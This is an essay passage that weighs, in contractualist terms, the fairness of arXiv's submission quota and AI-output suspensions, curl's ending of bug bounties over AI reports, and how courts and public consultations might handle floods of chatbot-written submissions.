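ArXiv's quota limits how much each person can submit, but it still allows two worthless papers a month. It mostly restrains prolific authors, good and bad alike. Avasthi (2026) objects that the quota ties the pace of science to moderators' time instead of to how much science people are doing. She points out that researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. Someone who finishes four sound papers a month would have 24 left over after a year. She could post them elsewhere, which weakens the objection, but fewer people may see them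 there. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit, so an author loses part of her allowance whenever a moderator wrongly rejects a paper.

A better quota would rise for authors whose earlier papers had proved sound. Newcomers could object that established researchers were allowed more submissions, but their own limit would be no lower than it is now. Moderators would have more work, but it would come from authors who had rarely wasted their time. It is hard to see who could reasonably reject this in favour of the present limit, unless established researchers submitted so many papers that they filled the queue.

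Bans differ greatly in what they forbid. Curl tried excluding reporters who used AI, but they could open new accounts the next day. Honest users of AI could also reject such a ban, and so could anyone whose device is safer because of their reports. When curl ended its rewards, Stenberg already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to a news report that Tsai quotes in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

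ArXiv suspends authors for a year if they submit AI output they haven't checked. CERN Courier (2026) describes what counts as proof, such as references to papers that don't exist, or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. After the year is up, arXiv may require an author to get some papers, typically three, through peer review before posting them. An author can avoid these penalties by reading her paper before she submits it, so she has little ground for rejecting the rule.

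Her co-authors may have stronger grounds for complaint. ArXiv normally holds every author responsible for the whole paper, so a statistician could be banned from submitting for a year because a colleague invented a reference in a paragraph she never saw. But when a paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv lets the collaboration find and punish whoever was at fault. The statistician could ask for similar treatment if she can show which part she wrote.

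Requiring clear proof protects honest authors from false accusations, but it also means that a cheat who deletes the model's notes and checks that the references exist will probably escape. Times Higher Education points to this difficulty in its headline, *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*.

### Whether the new rules are established practices

Of these rules, arXiv's ban on unchecked output comes closest to the needed, fair and widely accepted practices that Scanlon's Principle of Established Practices covers. Researchers accepted long before chatbots that they shouldn't cite papers that don't exist, and arXiv describes the suspensions as enforcing standards it already had. Someone who submits invented references violates that practice even if a moderator spots them in ten seconds.

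The quota is only a few weeks old, and those who set it call it temporary. People comply because the website enforces it, which isn't the same as accepting it. If a researcher gets around the limit by submitting through a colleague's account, the principle may not yet explain what is wrong with that. Other researchers can still complain that she jumps the queue, and arXiv can complain that she deceives it.

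People can help establish a norm where none is settled yet, as Avasthi does by criticising the quota in public. Curl's maintainers have set an example for other projects, several of which took their own break in the summer. If the habit spreads, reporters may come to accept that volunteers sometimes stop taking reports.

### Courts and public consultations

A court can't suspend hearings for July. Suppose Omar, who can't afford a lawyer, uses a chatbot to write his defence against eviction, and thousands of other tenants do the same. The clerks fall months behind. A filing fee would reduce the number of defences, but Omar could lose his home because of it. That gives him a stronger complaint than any clerk who has to work late or any taxpayer who has to help pay for another clerk. Omar has much less reason to object if the court quickly returns defences that cite invented cases and lets tenants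 correct them.

A public consultation can stay open to everyone and still fail because it receives too many submissions to read. Imagine that a city asks residents about moving a bus stop and gets 200 letters. A campaigner then sends 20,000 machine-written ones under false names, and the staff decide to read one letter in a hundred. Ada, who is blind, has written to say that the new stop has no safe crossing, but her letter now has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of being read. She can complain directly about the campaigner, who sent all 20,000 machine-written letters.

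If 20,000 real residents had each sent one letter with a chatbot's help, Ada would have the same small chance of being heard, but she couldn't reasonably ask her neighbours not to write. She could ask the city to use software to group letters that make the same point, and to have its staff read at least one from each group and every letter that fits none.
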